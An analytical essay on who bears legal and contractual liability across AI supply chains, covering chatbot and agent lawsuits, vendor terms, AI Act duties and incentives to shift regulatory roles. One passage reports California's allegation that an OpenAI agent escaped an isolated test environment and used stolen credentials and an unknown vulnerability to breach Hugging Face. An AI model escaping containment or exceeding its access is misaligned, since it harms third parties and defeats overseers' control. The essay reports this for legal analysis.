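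In February 2024 a small claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt C$812, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a remarkable submission. It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that Moffatt did not have to check one page against another.

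The tribunal ruled on the merits, but its decision carries limited weight. It does not bind other courts, Air Canada had produced little evidence, and the airline may not have meant to make the argument quite as the tribunal phrased it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the decision alongside Mobley as authority on who is responsible for an automated system's conduct. The two cases concern different firms in the chain. Moffatt recovered from the company that used the chatbot, without having to find out who had built it. California has since barred the defence that an AI acted on its own.

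### A developer testing its own models

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agent escaped from a test environment that should have been isolated, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had trained the models and was running the test itself, so it cannot point to a customer, a landlord or a user, as defendants in the cases above could.

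California relies on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that interferes with the safety or comfort of a whole community. Neither requires the state to show that OpenAI sold a product, employed anyone or had a contract with the victim. This could matter a great deal for internal models, whose status under the AI Act is uncertain. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges, as Smalley reports, that the company protects its public models but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" while it trains and experiments.

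The suit tests whether a developer is legally responsible for an agent that acts against its instructions. OpenAI could say that it neither ordered nor wanted the attack. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports Bonta's reply that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security. Blycha and colleagues support this position more generally, arguing that the legal test is whether a firm could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would come about. On that view, a firm that knows its agents behave unpredictably cannot use the unpredictability as an excuse.

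OpenAI has responded publicly that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. It says it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The point about other laboratories may help OpenAI show that it met industry standards, but it also makes the danger look more foreseeable.

The state's nuisance claim may fail. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld the liability of companies that had promoted lead paint for homes despite knowing it was hazardous, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to extend nuisance law to the marketing of opioids. OpenAI's case differs from both because the state objects to the company's own conduct as well as to a product it sold. Bonta wants the company to change its practices, surrender the profits from them, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The court has not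 yet issued any rulings.

Florida's attorney general sued in June 2026, treating ChatGPT as a consumer product. The claims include strict liability, negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. The complaint (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) names five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman. Suing every company in the group makes it harder for one of them to avoid liability by showing that another ran the product.

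### Facts that outweighed a label

Suppliers' claims to be mere vendors failed mainly when customers had delegated a decision to the software. This depended on how much judgement the software exercised and whether the customer really reviewed the result. A landlord that cannot override a score has delegated the decision, whatever the terms of its contract with the supplier. The supplier's claim succeeded where the customer chose the criteria and the software only applied them, as in the Connecticut case.

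Character Technologies came within product liability law because it controlled the design of its product. Google did not run the app, but was brought in because of its alleged part in developing the model. Design control does not depend on a delegated decision, so it also reaches developers whose products talk to people without making decisions about them.

Only some claims depended on what a firm knew or intended. Google faced the aiding and abetting claim because of what its staff allegedly knew, while Mobley lost his claim of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged that Workday intended to discriminate. What a firm knew is also the easiest fact for it to hide. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that in May 2026 a magistrate judge let Workday withhold its bias-testing data from the plaintiffs, because its lawyers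 had curated the data and legal privilege protected it. The ruling encourages firms to test their tools, since plaintiffs cannot easily use the results against them, but an applicant may never learn whether a vendor knew its tool was biased and kept selling it.

Every vendor earns money from its product, and no court in these cases treated that income alone as a reason to hold a firm responsible. Charging a fee helps define a consumer reporting agency, and profits affect what California can recover from OpenAI, but neither shows who made a decision or designed a feature.

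Most of the rulings against a claimed role came before any court had weighed the evidence. Of the two decisions on the merits, one went against an airline that had deployed a chatbot, and the other went mostly in favour of a screening supplier. Someone judging a vendor's claim to be a bystander can therefore use these cases to decide what to examine, above all who set the criteria and who could change the result, but not to estimate how often the claim will fail at trial.

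## Contracts that move the burden

OpenAI's terms of use may do little to protect it from a claim by the family of a child who died. Terms count for more between two companies, because courts usually let businesses decide how to share a loss. A model developer and an integrator can agree that the developer will pay only a small part of any damage its model causes, and a court will normally hold the integrator to that agreement.

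A contract between firms binds only those firms. It can move the cost of a breach from one to the other, but it normally doesn't change which firm has the legal duty, so an authority can still fine the integrator. A rejected applicant can still sue any firm that the law makes liable to her, because she never accepted the contract's terms, and some laws void liability waivers. The AI Act's rebranding rule may be an exception, because it allows for contracts that allocate a provider's obligations differently.

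Sometimes a contract cannot even move the cost. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal stopped the supermarket chain Safeway from recovering a competition-law penalty from the directors and employees it blamed, because the penalty was for the company's own wrong. A vendor's promise to pay its customers' regulatory fines may therefore be unenforceable in some countries.

### The usual clauses

Contracts on personal data usually begin by naming each firm's role. Anthropic's *Subprocessor List*, for example, covers data for which the company "acts as a data processor", such as data it receives through enterprise customers. The label does not determine the firm's role, but it helps the customer when the contract also requires the vendor to follow the customer's instructions. The customer can then sue if the vendor uses the data for its own purposes.

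Most vendors promise to obey the laws that govern their own business and leave customers to obey the rest. Microsoft's standard data protection addendum has long accepted responsibility for complying with laws that apply to technology suppliers generally, but not those specific to a customer's industry. This division makes sense for a spreadsheet, because its maker cannot know every payroll rule, but less sense for a CV-ranking tool, because the integrator designed the scores that may breach employment law. If the employer has also promised the integrator that its use of the tool will be lawful, a ruling that the scores are discriminatory could put the employer in breach of that contract.

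Vendors also ban certain uses. OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid customers to "use any method to extract data from the Services" except as its APIs permit. An integrator that wants to test the model for bias should therefore do so through the API. A customer that breaks such a rule may lose its access or indemnity. A ban on high-risk uses can also affect who counts as the provider under the AI Act.

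Clauses on accuracy make the customer responsible for checking results. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use required users to evaluate output before relying on it, with human review where appropriate. A recruiter can do this for a summary of one CV. But if a tool ranks women with career breaks slightly too low, the pattern appears only across thousands of rankings, so a recruiter checking them one at a time won't see it.

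Limits on liability usually come in two layers. The first excludes whole kinds of loss. ConductAtlas (2026), an archive that tracks companies' terms, reproduces a clause from OpenAI's business terms under which neither side is liable for "indirect, punitive, incidental, special, consequential, or exemplary damages". This helps the developer more than the customer, because the customer is more likely to suffer large indirect losses when a model fails.

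The second layer caps whatever liability remains. OpenAI's 2023 business terms set the cap at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022), which analyses technology contracts in general, advises vendors not to waste effort seeking a lower cap, and customers not to waste effort seeking unlimited liability.

AI providers can indemnify their customers, as well as the reverse. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, the company covers API customers against claims that their output "infringes a third party's intellectual property right". It withdraws this cover if the customer or its end users "knew or should have known" that the output was infringing. According to ConductAtlas, this is one of six such conditions, and another excludes customers who "disabled, ignored, or did not use"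 relevant protective features. That exclusion helps safety by giving customers a financial reason to leave filters on.

However, this indemnity covers claims by copyright owners, not those by rejected job applicants. Under the 2023 business terms, customers also had to indemnify OpenAI against claims over the applications they built. If an applicant had sued OpenAI over an integrator's CV-ranking tool, the integrator might have had to pay OpenAI's costs as well as its own.

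Some contracts pass duties to the end user. According to a ConductAtlas change log, the 30 September 2026 terms for OpenAI's autonomous agents, called Dots, require users to give an agent clear instructions, set appropriate limits and monitor what it does. The terms also make users liable for the transactions it makes on their behalf. Users can reasonably be expected to set a spending limit, but if an agent ignores the limit, only OpenAI can repair the agent, and the user still owes the seller.

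### What surveys of vendor terms found

Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares a sample of AI vendors' contracts with ordinary agreements for online software. The data came from TermScout, a company that evaluates technology contracts. They are at least twenty months old, since Law Journal Newsletters (2025) published some of the same figures in April 2025.

| Term in the contract | AI vendors | Online software generally |
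|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Vendor warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Vendor commits to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Vendor may use customer data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

Mack also reports that 33% of the AI vendors indemnified customers against intellectual property claims.

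Liability caps are nearly as common in other software contracts as in AI contracts. The contracts differ more in what vendors promise. An employer whose ranking tool doesn't work as its manual describes will often have no warranty to rely on and would need another basis for its claim. By contrast, a vendor that makes no promise about legal compliance must still obey the law, so its customer loses only the chance to sue it for breaking that promise.

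These percentages need some caution because Mack does not state how many AI contracts were in the sample or how TermScout chose them. TermScout also sells certificates for vendors' contracts, as its *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* explains, so it gains if buyers distrust uncertified contracts. A count of clauses also gives a cap of one month's fees the same weight as a cap of ten years' fees.

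Terms may have changed since. Thoughtriver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (July 2026), a practical guide from a company that sells contract software, lists regulatory compliance among the clauses that are becoming standard, but accuracy warranties, liability for false output and indemnities over training data as still in dispute. The guide does not count contracts, so it cannot show how much the figures have changed.

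### How Anthropic became Microsoft's subprocessor

A new contract can change a firm's role while its product stays the same. Microsoft lets business customers use Anthropic's models inside its Copilot assistant. At first, customers that switched them on dealt directly with Anthropic, under its commercial terms and data processing agreement. According to Microsoft's documentation at the time, quoted in *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants*, their data left all environments managed by Microsoft. Microsoft's customer agreements, audit requirements, service levels and promise to defend customers against copyright claims did not apply.

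On 7 January 2026 Anthropic became a subprocessor for Microsoft, a firm that a processor hires to handle personal data for the processor's customers. Microsoft's *Connect to AI subprocessor* explains that Anthropic now works under Microsoft's oversight, and that Microsoft's product terms and data protection addendum cover the use of Anthropic's models, as does the copyright promise in products that carry it. Microsoft says it ended the older "independent processor" setting for its Office applications on 1 May.

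| Question | Earlier arrangement | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose terms govern the use of Anthropic's models? | Anthropic's | Microsoft's |
| Who answers to the customer for Anthropic's handling of personal data? | Anthropic | Microsoft |
| Does Microsoft's copyright promise apply? | No | Yes, in covered products |

The customer is better off in one important respect, because under the GDPR a processor remains fully liable to the controller if its subprocessor fails to meet its data protection obligations. A company that finds its staff's data in the wrong place can therefore claim against Microsoft without working out which firm mishandled it. This contract moved the burden towards a firm that can bear it and can supervise Anthropic better than most customers could.

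The change did not bring Anthropic's models under Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data within the EU, and Microsoft left them off by default in the EU, the UK and the European Free Trade Association countries. The change affected only data protection and commercial terms. Under the AI Act, Anthropic is still the provider of its models, and Microsoft is the provider of Copilot.

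### A €3 million loss under a €200,000 cap

Suppose the integrator pays the model developer €200,000 a year, and their contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. The tool then wrongly rejects thousands of applicants. The integrator must pay them €3 million in compensation, and experts trace the whole loss to the model.

The developer caused the entire loss, but the integrator can recover only €200,000 from it and bears the other €2.8 million. The developer may pay nothing if the contract excludes indirect losses and a court regards compensation to applicants as an indirect loss.

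The result is worse if the integrator is insolvent. Suppose it has only €500,000 of its own, no insurance and no other creditors. The applicants then share that money and the developer's €200,000, and €2.3 million of their loss goes unpaid.

| Situation | Developer pays | Integrator pays | Applicants' unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent integrator, cap of €200,000 | €200,000 | €2.8 million | None |
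| Insolvent integrator, cap of €200,000 | €200,000 | €500,000 | €2.3 million |
| Insolvent integrator, cap of €1 million | €1 million | €500,000 | €1.5 million |
| No cap | €3 million | Nothing | None |

If the integrator is solvent, the cap only affects which company pays. If the integrator is insolvent, the cap also affects how much the applicants receive, although they had no say in setting it. They can avoid the cap by suing the developer directly, but only if the law gives them a claim against it. Because an indemnity from a bankrupt firm is worth very little, an employer that buys such a tool should ask the integrator for proof of insurance as well as an indemnity.

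### Why a customer might accept a cap

A cap can be a reasonable bargain. If the chance of the €3 million loss is 2% a year, the expected loss is €60,000 a year, and the cap limits the developer's share to €4,000. Without a cap, the developer would have to charge about €56,000 more to cover the rest, a 28% increase. Many customers would prefer the lower price, particularly if they only use the model to draft advertisements.

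The developer also cannot easily adjust its price to each customer's risk, because it often does not know how the customer will use the model. The integrator does know, and it can insure that specific use. Insurers prefer liability with a known maximum. Unlimited liability is especially hard to insure for a widely used model, because a fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

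But caps also affect how much care the developer takes. Suppose a test costing €20,000 a year would find and remove the fault. The test is worth running because it prevents an expected loss of €60,000. But under the cap it saves the developer only €4,000, so the developer has no financial reason to run it for this customer alone. If six integrators with the same contract face the same fault, the developer saves €24,000, which is more than the test costs. Caps therefore reduce care most where a fault affects few customers, for example if the model misreads the school certificates of one small country.

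The argument for caps assumes that customers have a choice, and some do. IAPP's *Contracting around AI* notes that customers can buy more expensive enterprise plans with higher caps. Negotiation also seems to help. Legal Evolution found secondary caps, which set a separate and usually higher limit for particular claims such as data breaches, in just over 6% of vendors' standard forms but more than 32% of negotiated agreements. Companies that negotiate may also have larger or riskier projects, which could explain some of the difference. Still, a small integrator that has to accept the standard form will usually get the lower limit, even if it would pay for a higher one.

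### The written agreement under Article 25(4)

The AI Act makes one contract between these firms compulsory. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and each firm that supplies something used in or integrated into that system must agree in writing on the necessary "information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance". The agreement must reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art and enable the provider to comply fully with the Act. The Digital Omnibus added AI models to the list of supplies, so firms can no longer argue that a model is not a tool or component.

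The Article does not list specific documents. Schnurr derives a list from the provider's own duties, and for the CV-ranking tool it would include:

- the risks the developer has identified, what it did about them and how far it tested the model
- the general content and quality of the training data, with known gaps and the results of any bias assessments
- how the model's performance varies between contexts, and what might make it worse
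- prompt notice of updates, vulnerabilities and serious incidents, including incidents at other customers
- relevant logs, if the integrator suspects that the tool presents a risk.

Suppliers need some protection against open-ended requests, especially if they have thousands of customers. Schnurr would require them to answer only requests necessary for a specific legal obligation, and would allow broader requests for inputs that affect the system's risks more. The developer of the model that reads the CVs would have to disclose more than the company that stores them. For highly sensitive information, Schnurr suggests disclosure to an authority or a trusted third party instead of the integrator, but concedes that Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for this.

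Article 25(4) is harder to apply if the integrator builds on another company's chat assistant and has no contract with the developer of the underlying model. The article seems to require an agreement with every supplier, although the integrator may not know them all. Schnurr would limit the duty to firms that contract directly with the integrator for the high-risk system. The assistant's vendor would then collect what the integrator needs from the model developer. This is more practical than dozens of separate agreements, but it works only if the vendor has secured the same rights from the developer. Otherwise, the developer's information does not reach the integrator, and on Schnurr's reading the developer has not breached Article 25(4).

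Schnurr would also exempt suppliers from the duty if they clearly rule out high-risk uses, unless their marketing or other conduct shows that they accepted such a use. This exception, which the Article lacks, would protect a supplier that never knew of the integrator's tool, but it would also let large suppliers escape the duty by adding a standard exclusion to their terms.

The Omnibus added breaches of Article 25(4) to the Act's list of breaches that carry specified fines. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the maximum fine is the same as for model providers, €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, and for the slightly larger "small mid-caps", the lower figure applies, so a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would face a fine of at most €3 million. The Article 25(4) duty starts at the same time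 as the other high-risk duties.

The new provision refers to the obligations of "providers and operators". This covers model developers, which are providers. A company that only sells labelled training data is arguably neither, because the Act defines operators as providers, deployers, importers and similar roles, but not every supplier. Such a company may owe the integrator a written agreement without facing this fine if it refuses.

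The fine gives a model developer a stronger reason to cooperate than the contract does. If the developer withholds its test results, the integrator's claim for breach of contract may fall under the same €200,000 cap as any other claim. But the integrator also risks a fine, because Article 25(4) requires both firms to conclude the agreement. An authority must consider each firm's degree of responsibility when it sets a fine, so an integrator should keep records of every request the developer refused or ignored.

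Standard terms could reduce the imbalance between the contracting parties. Article 25(4) allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms, which it must publish free of charge. As of early December 2026, it does not seem to have recommended any. The Omnibus left this part of the paragraph unchanged, so it still mentions tools, services, components and processes but not AI models. The omission is unlikely to prevent the Office from covering models, since a model can easily count as a component.

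Until then, firms can borrow from other templates. SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), drafted by a British association for technology law, include a clause on third parties that supply providers. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are for public bodies that buy AI, and the Commission describes them as a working document, not an official position. For information about the model itself, Schnurr recommends starting from the documentation form in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and adding what the high-risk duties require.

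Schnurr warns that voluntary cooperation may fail after a serious incident, when the integrator needs it most. The developer then has reason to say little, because anything it discloses could support a claim against it. The agreement should therefore set deadlines for answering questions after an incident and specify what happens if the developer misses them. The integrator should negotiate these terms before it builds its tool around the model, while it can still choose another supplier.

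## Do role-based rules cause firms to shed duties?

A firm that finds a duty expensive can pass on the cost by contract, or it can change its role so that the duty falls on someone else. Critics argue that role-based rules themselves invite firms to change role. The argument has four premises:

- Duties differ sharply between roles.
- A firm can change its role for less than it saves.
- Authorities are unlikely to reject the new role and penalise the firm.
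- The firm that inherits the duties cannot perform them as well.

The premises about cost and enforcement explain why a firm would change its legal role. The premise about the firm that inherits the duties explains why a job applicant should care, since she loses nothing if an equally capable firm takes over the work.

### What a provider could save

Yew and colleagues cite compliance costs of up to €400,000 and an overhead of up to 17% on development costs as a motive for avoision. Both figures come from a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies carried out for the European Commission in late 2020. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that the full 17% applies only to a company that isn't already doing any of the required work.

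The 17% also combines the costs of two roles. It represents about €29,300 on a system that costs €170,000 to develop, but about €7,800 of that pays for human oversight, mostly by the firm that uses the system. A vendor that stopped being the provider could shed at most the remaining €21,500, or about 13% of the development cost.

Most vendors would save less, because they already test their products and keep some records. After allowing for this, the Commission expected a provider to spend €6,000 to €7,000 per system. It expected a deployer to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on oversight. On these figures, a deployer could end up paying more than the provider, which is strong evidence against the claim that duties differ sharply.

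The difference is much larger for a firm without a quality management system (documented procedures for controlling design, testing and records). The AI Act requires only providers of high-risk systems to have one. CEPS estimated that a new one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain.

These numbers led to a dispute in 2021. Mueller wrote in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, published by the think tank Center for Data Innovation, that a typical small or mid-sized firm deploying a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. CEPS replied that he had probably added a year's maintenance to the highest set-up cost for a quality management system, which only providers need. It also rejected the €31 billion total because it applied the 17% to all AI investment, while CEPS expected only about a tenth of systems to be high-risk. A Commission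 official told Tech Monitor that the €400,000 was a maximum for firms starting from scratch and came from the medical devices sector.

Mueller defended counting the quality management system. Commission staff called this "misleading" because most companies that make AI already have one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Each side may be right about some firms. A medical device maker already has such a system and would save little by giving up the provider role, while a start-up that sells a CV-ranking tool may well have none.

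Some later estimates come from interested parties. According to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*, the trade body DIGITALEUROPE estimates that a firm of about 50 people would pay €320,000 to €600,000 at first, then up to €150,000 a year. An analysis on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform estimates €301,200 for a small or medium-sized firm, or €229,444 if the firm uses publicly funded support centres. For general-purpose models, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated costs under the European Parliament's draft at 0.07% to 1.34% of the capital needed to build the model.

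| Estimate | Amount | Whom it describes |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2021 | €6,000–7,000 per system | Providers with good existing practice |
| CEPS | €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year | Providers that need a new quality management system |
| DIGITALEUROPE | €320,000–600,000, then up to €150,000 a year | Makers of regulated products with about 50 staff |
| Digital Skills and Jobs Platform | €229,444–301,200 | Small and medium-sized firms |
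| The Future Society | 0.07%–1.34% of capital cost | Developers of general-purpose models |

A laboratory that spends €100 million building a model would therefore pay at most €1.34 million, which gives it little reason to reorganise its business. A small integrator with no quality management system has much more reason to do so.

Late technical standards raise the costs. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that providers would pay about 34% more without them. This average comes from a small survey of companies, which stood to benefit from a delay and may have exaggerated. But the average appears to count the 40% of respondents who gave no figure as expecting no increase, which would make it too low.

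### When changing role pays

A firm that cares only about money would change its role if

S > C + p × F

where S is the saving, C is the cost of changing role (including lost sales), p is the chance that an authority discovers and rejects the new role, and F is the fine.

Yew and colleagues mention the EU AI Act's top fine, €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, but under Article 99 that fine applies only to banned practices. A firm that wrongly disclaims a provider's duties faces a maximum of €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms. The same maximum applies to a supplier that breaches Article 25(4).

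Suppose an integrator needs a new quality management system, which would cost €400,000 over two years. It could avoid this by selling its ranking tool as a kit of parts, which would cost €100,000 in redesign and lost sales. Changing role would then save money if the expected fine is below €300,000. These amounts are illustrative, but they show how much the choice depends on the firm's size.

| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Changing role pays if the chance of that fine is below |
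|---|---|---|
| €20 million (small firm) | €600,000 | 50% |
| €100 million (small mid-cap) | €3 million | 10% |
| €2 billion | €60 million | 0.5% |

An authority might also make the integrator do the work it avoided. The small firm's break-even chance then falls from 50% to 30%, but it rises to 65% if the fine is only a tenth of the maximum. If the integrator already has a quality management system, changing its role might save it only €7,000 on this tool, so it would not spend €100,000 on the change even if it were certain to escape a fine.

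Article 99 allows authorities to consider what the firm gained from the infringement when they set the fine. But a fine that only equals the saving deters few firms unless they are almost certain to pay it. If the integrator has a 10% chance of being fined, a fine equal to its €400,000 saving costs it only €40,000 on average.

The cost of changing role is the least certain number, and none of the estimates above includes it. Adding a line to the terms costs a firm almost nothing, but selling a kit of parts instead of a finished product requires engineers, and some retailers will prefer a competitor's finished product.

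Customers who understand that they are inheriting duties will also want a lower price. If the integrator has fifty customers and each inherits work costing €20,000, they should demand discounts totalling €1 million, which is more than the integrator saves. Changing role then loses the integrator money even without a fine, unless customers fail to notice the duties, don't intend to perform them, or have no other supplier. This objection is weaker when the customer is a small employer that never reads the AI Act than when it is a bank with a legal department.

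### How likely a penalty is

To penalise the integrator, an authority has to notice the kit of parts and then win the argument about who its provider is. If it has a 10% chance of noticing and then a 50% chance of winning, the chance of a penalty is 5%. In the example, a 5% chance would deter the firm with a turnover of €2 billion but neither of the smaller firms.

The high-risk duties have no enforcement record yet, but judging by staff numbers, many claimed roles will probably go unexamined. In its working document, the European Commission expected the AI Office to supervise at least 230 systems built on general-purpose models, up to 100 more on large platforms, and hundreds of small ones. It asked for 50 additional people to enforce the rules, or about one for every seven systems, not counting the small ones. National authorities, which will supervise most independent integrators, report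 shortages of money and experts, whom private companies also want to hire.

Authorities also need to know which firms to look at. In 2025 the Commission proposed that providers should no longer have to register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk category. It estimated this would save €100 per company and at most €148,500 a year across the EU, which is very little to save by giving up a list of the firms that have claimed an exemption. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 still included the duty to register.

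Data protection law gives some evidence of what happens when an authority checks the role a firm claims. The British and Austrian regulators rejected several firms' claims to be processors, but the British audits led to no announced fines and the Austrian decision on Microsoft's school software imposed no fine.

Lawsuits can also deter firms. SafeRent's settlement of about $2.3 million was larger than the highest fine the small firm in the example could face. A firm that gives an authority misleading information in reply to a request risks a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover under Article 99. Each customer that inherits a duty is also a potential witness, though it may say nothing until something goes wrong.

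### What the inheriting firm can see

*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) examines how accountability fragments when several interdependent firms contribute to one AI product. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work. It finds that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, and that users, who know their own purposes, may not know about weaknesses that someone further up the chain has already found.

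Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a firm at the end of the chain may not know about a risk. Its suppliers may keep the information confidential, they may not know about the risk either, or the risk may arise only when their components interact. For example, a language model might summarise part-time work accurately, and a scoring module might work well on full CVs but give low scores to the model's shorter summaries of part-time careers. Neither supplier would find this fault by testing its own component.

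Microsoft funded this research, but the conclusion that regulators should pay more attention to suppliers hardly favours a large supplier.

A wrong result is also hard to trace to its cause. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, point out that different inputs can lead an AI system to the same output. A retailer that sees a low score for a good candidate therefore cannot tell from the score whether the model, the weights or the job description caused it. Firms also rarely disclose whose models and data they depend on.

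Outsiders have trouble finding these connections too. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues extracted relationships between about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, but they warn that such documents omit private deals. A retailer is unlikely to learn more about its vendor's suppliers unless the vendor tells it. According to *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), firms that work with high-risk systems already struggle to get compliance information, particularly for open-source models.

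Duties should not always stay with the supplier. The retailer can perform some of them better than any vendor because it knows which skills the job needs and can watch how recruiters use the ranking. But the AI Act already gives most of those duties to deployers. When the retailer becomes the provider, it mostly takes on the remaining ones, such as checking training data and documenting the design, which require access to the system's internals. Of the four premises, this one has the best support. The help that a first provider must now give should make that access easier to get, unless the provider has clearly excluded high-risk uses and so owes no help.

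### How a duty on one firm can lower safety

A badly placed duty can reduce safety even if no firm changes its role. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with a game between a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it.

In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the firms choose. The developer adds an amount of safety *a*, then the specialist sees the result and adds *b*, so final safety is *s* = *a* + *b*. The product earns revenue *r* per unit of safety. The developer receives a share *δ* of the revenue, and each firm's cost rises with the square of what it adds:

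- developer's payoff = *δrs* − *c*₀*a*²
- specialist's payoff = (1 − *δ*)*rs* − *c*₁*b*²

Suppose each unit of final safety brings in revenue of 2, split equally between the two firms, and both cost coefficients are 0.5. Each firm's payoff is then final safety minus half the square of the safety it adds. Each firm gains 1 in revenue per unit of safety, and its marginal cost equals the amount it has added, so it stops at 1. Final safety is 2, and each firm earns 1.5.

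Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a final safety of at least 1.6 and requires nothing of the developer. The developer can stop investing, because the specialist must then reach 1.6 alone and still earns 0.32 by doing so. The developer's payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.6, but final safety falls from 2 to 1.6. Without the rule, if the developer had invested nothing, final safety and its own payoff would both have been 1, so it had a good reason to invest.

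With these numbers, a floor that applies only to the specialist reduces safety if it is set between 1.5 and 2. Below 1.5, the developer earns more by continuing to add 1. At exactly 2, safety does not fall, but the specialist does all the work and earns nothing.

Suppose the regulator keeps the floor of 1.6 and also requires the developer to add at least 0.8. If the developer adds only 0.8, the specialist adds 1, so final safety is 1.8 and the developer earns 1.48. The developer would earn 1.5 by adding 1, so it adds 1 and final safety returns to 2.

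| Floor on the developer | Floor on the specialist | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| None | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

In the last row, both firms earn more than they would without regulation. They could not reach this result through a promise alone, because once the developer had added 1.2, the specialist would earn slightly more by adding only 1. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some firms call for regulation.

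They also prove that the backfiring effect is general for costs of this form. For any fixed split that gives both firms a share of the revenue, some floor on the specialist alone lowers safety.

The model provides limited evidence about role-shedding. Its roles are fixed, so it cannot show whether a firm would change role to escape a duty. The example also holds the split fixed, whereas in the full game the firms negotiate it after the regulator announces the floors, so a specialist left with 0.32 might demand a larger share. The model assumes that the specialist can replace any safety work the developer skips, which is doubtful if the specialist cannot see inside the AI model. It contains no data from real companies, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how common or large it is.

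### Lobbying over who should carry the duties

In this model, a developer earns more when the law regulates only the specialist than with no regulation, so it has reason to lobby for such a law. Large developers made a similar case while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. Time magazine reported in 2023 that Microsoft and Google had argued for placing the strictest duties on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use, not on those that build general-purpose systems. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers might use it in high-risk ways.

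Some governments were receptive. The member states' negotiating text of December 2022 would have released providers of general-purpose systems from high-risk duties if they had excluded all high-risk uses in good faith. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for models and preferred to regulate applications. Belgium had earlier asked, in comments to the Council of the European Union (2021), whether firms could settle responsibility in their contracts, and warned that the firms using AI systems might then end up with all of it. The final Act gave model developers their own duties, though lighter than those of providers of high-risk systems.

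The lobbying before the Digital Omnibus mostly sought to reduce firms' duties rather than move them to other firms. EAIF's industry paper *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025) asked for a delay of at least 12 to 24 months and for the removal or narrowing of provisions that add burden "without safety gain". *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, used the same cost figures as DIGITALEUROPE to argue for lighter rules. The Commission's working document does record businesses' calls to "simplify the allocation of responsibilities", but this refers to the division of work between supervisory authorities.

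The earlier lobbying shows that developers understood the value of a role with fewer duties. It is weaker evidence that they would restructure a product to get one. Their argument may also have been sincere, since a developer that cannot foresee its customers' uses would make the same one.

The Official Journal of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reduced the incentive to change role in one respect, by simplifying documentation for small and medium-sized firms and small mid-caps. The Commission had estimated that this would save a small mid-cap about €2,000 per high-risk system, far less than a new quality management system costs.

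### Other reasons for the same pattern

Firms would divide AI work between them even if every role carried the same duties. Cen and colleagues explain that supply chains arise because specialisation makes firms more efficient. An integrator that knows recruitment has no reason to train its own language model, and licensing one made sense before the AI Act existed. A separation between two firms is therefore not suspicious in itself, but it deserves more attention if it appears shortly before a duty starts, makes the product worse or more expensive, and leaves the same people in control.

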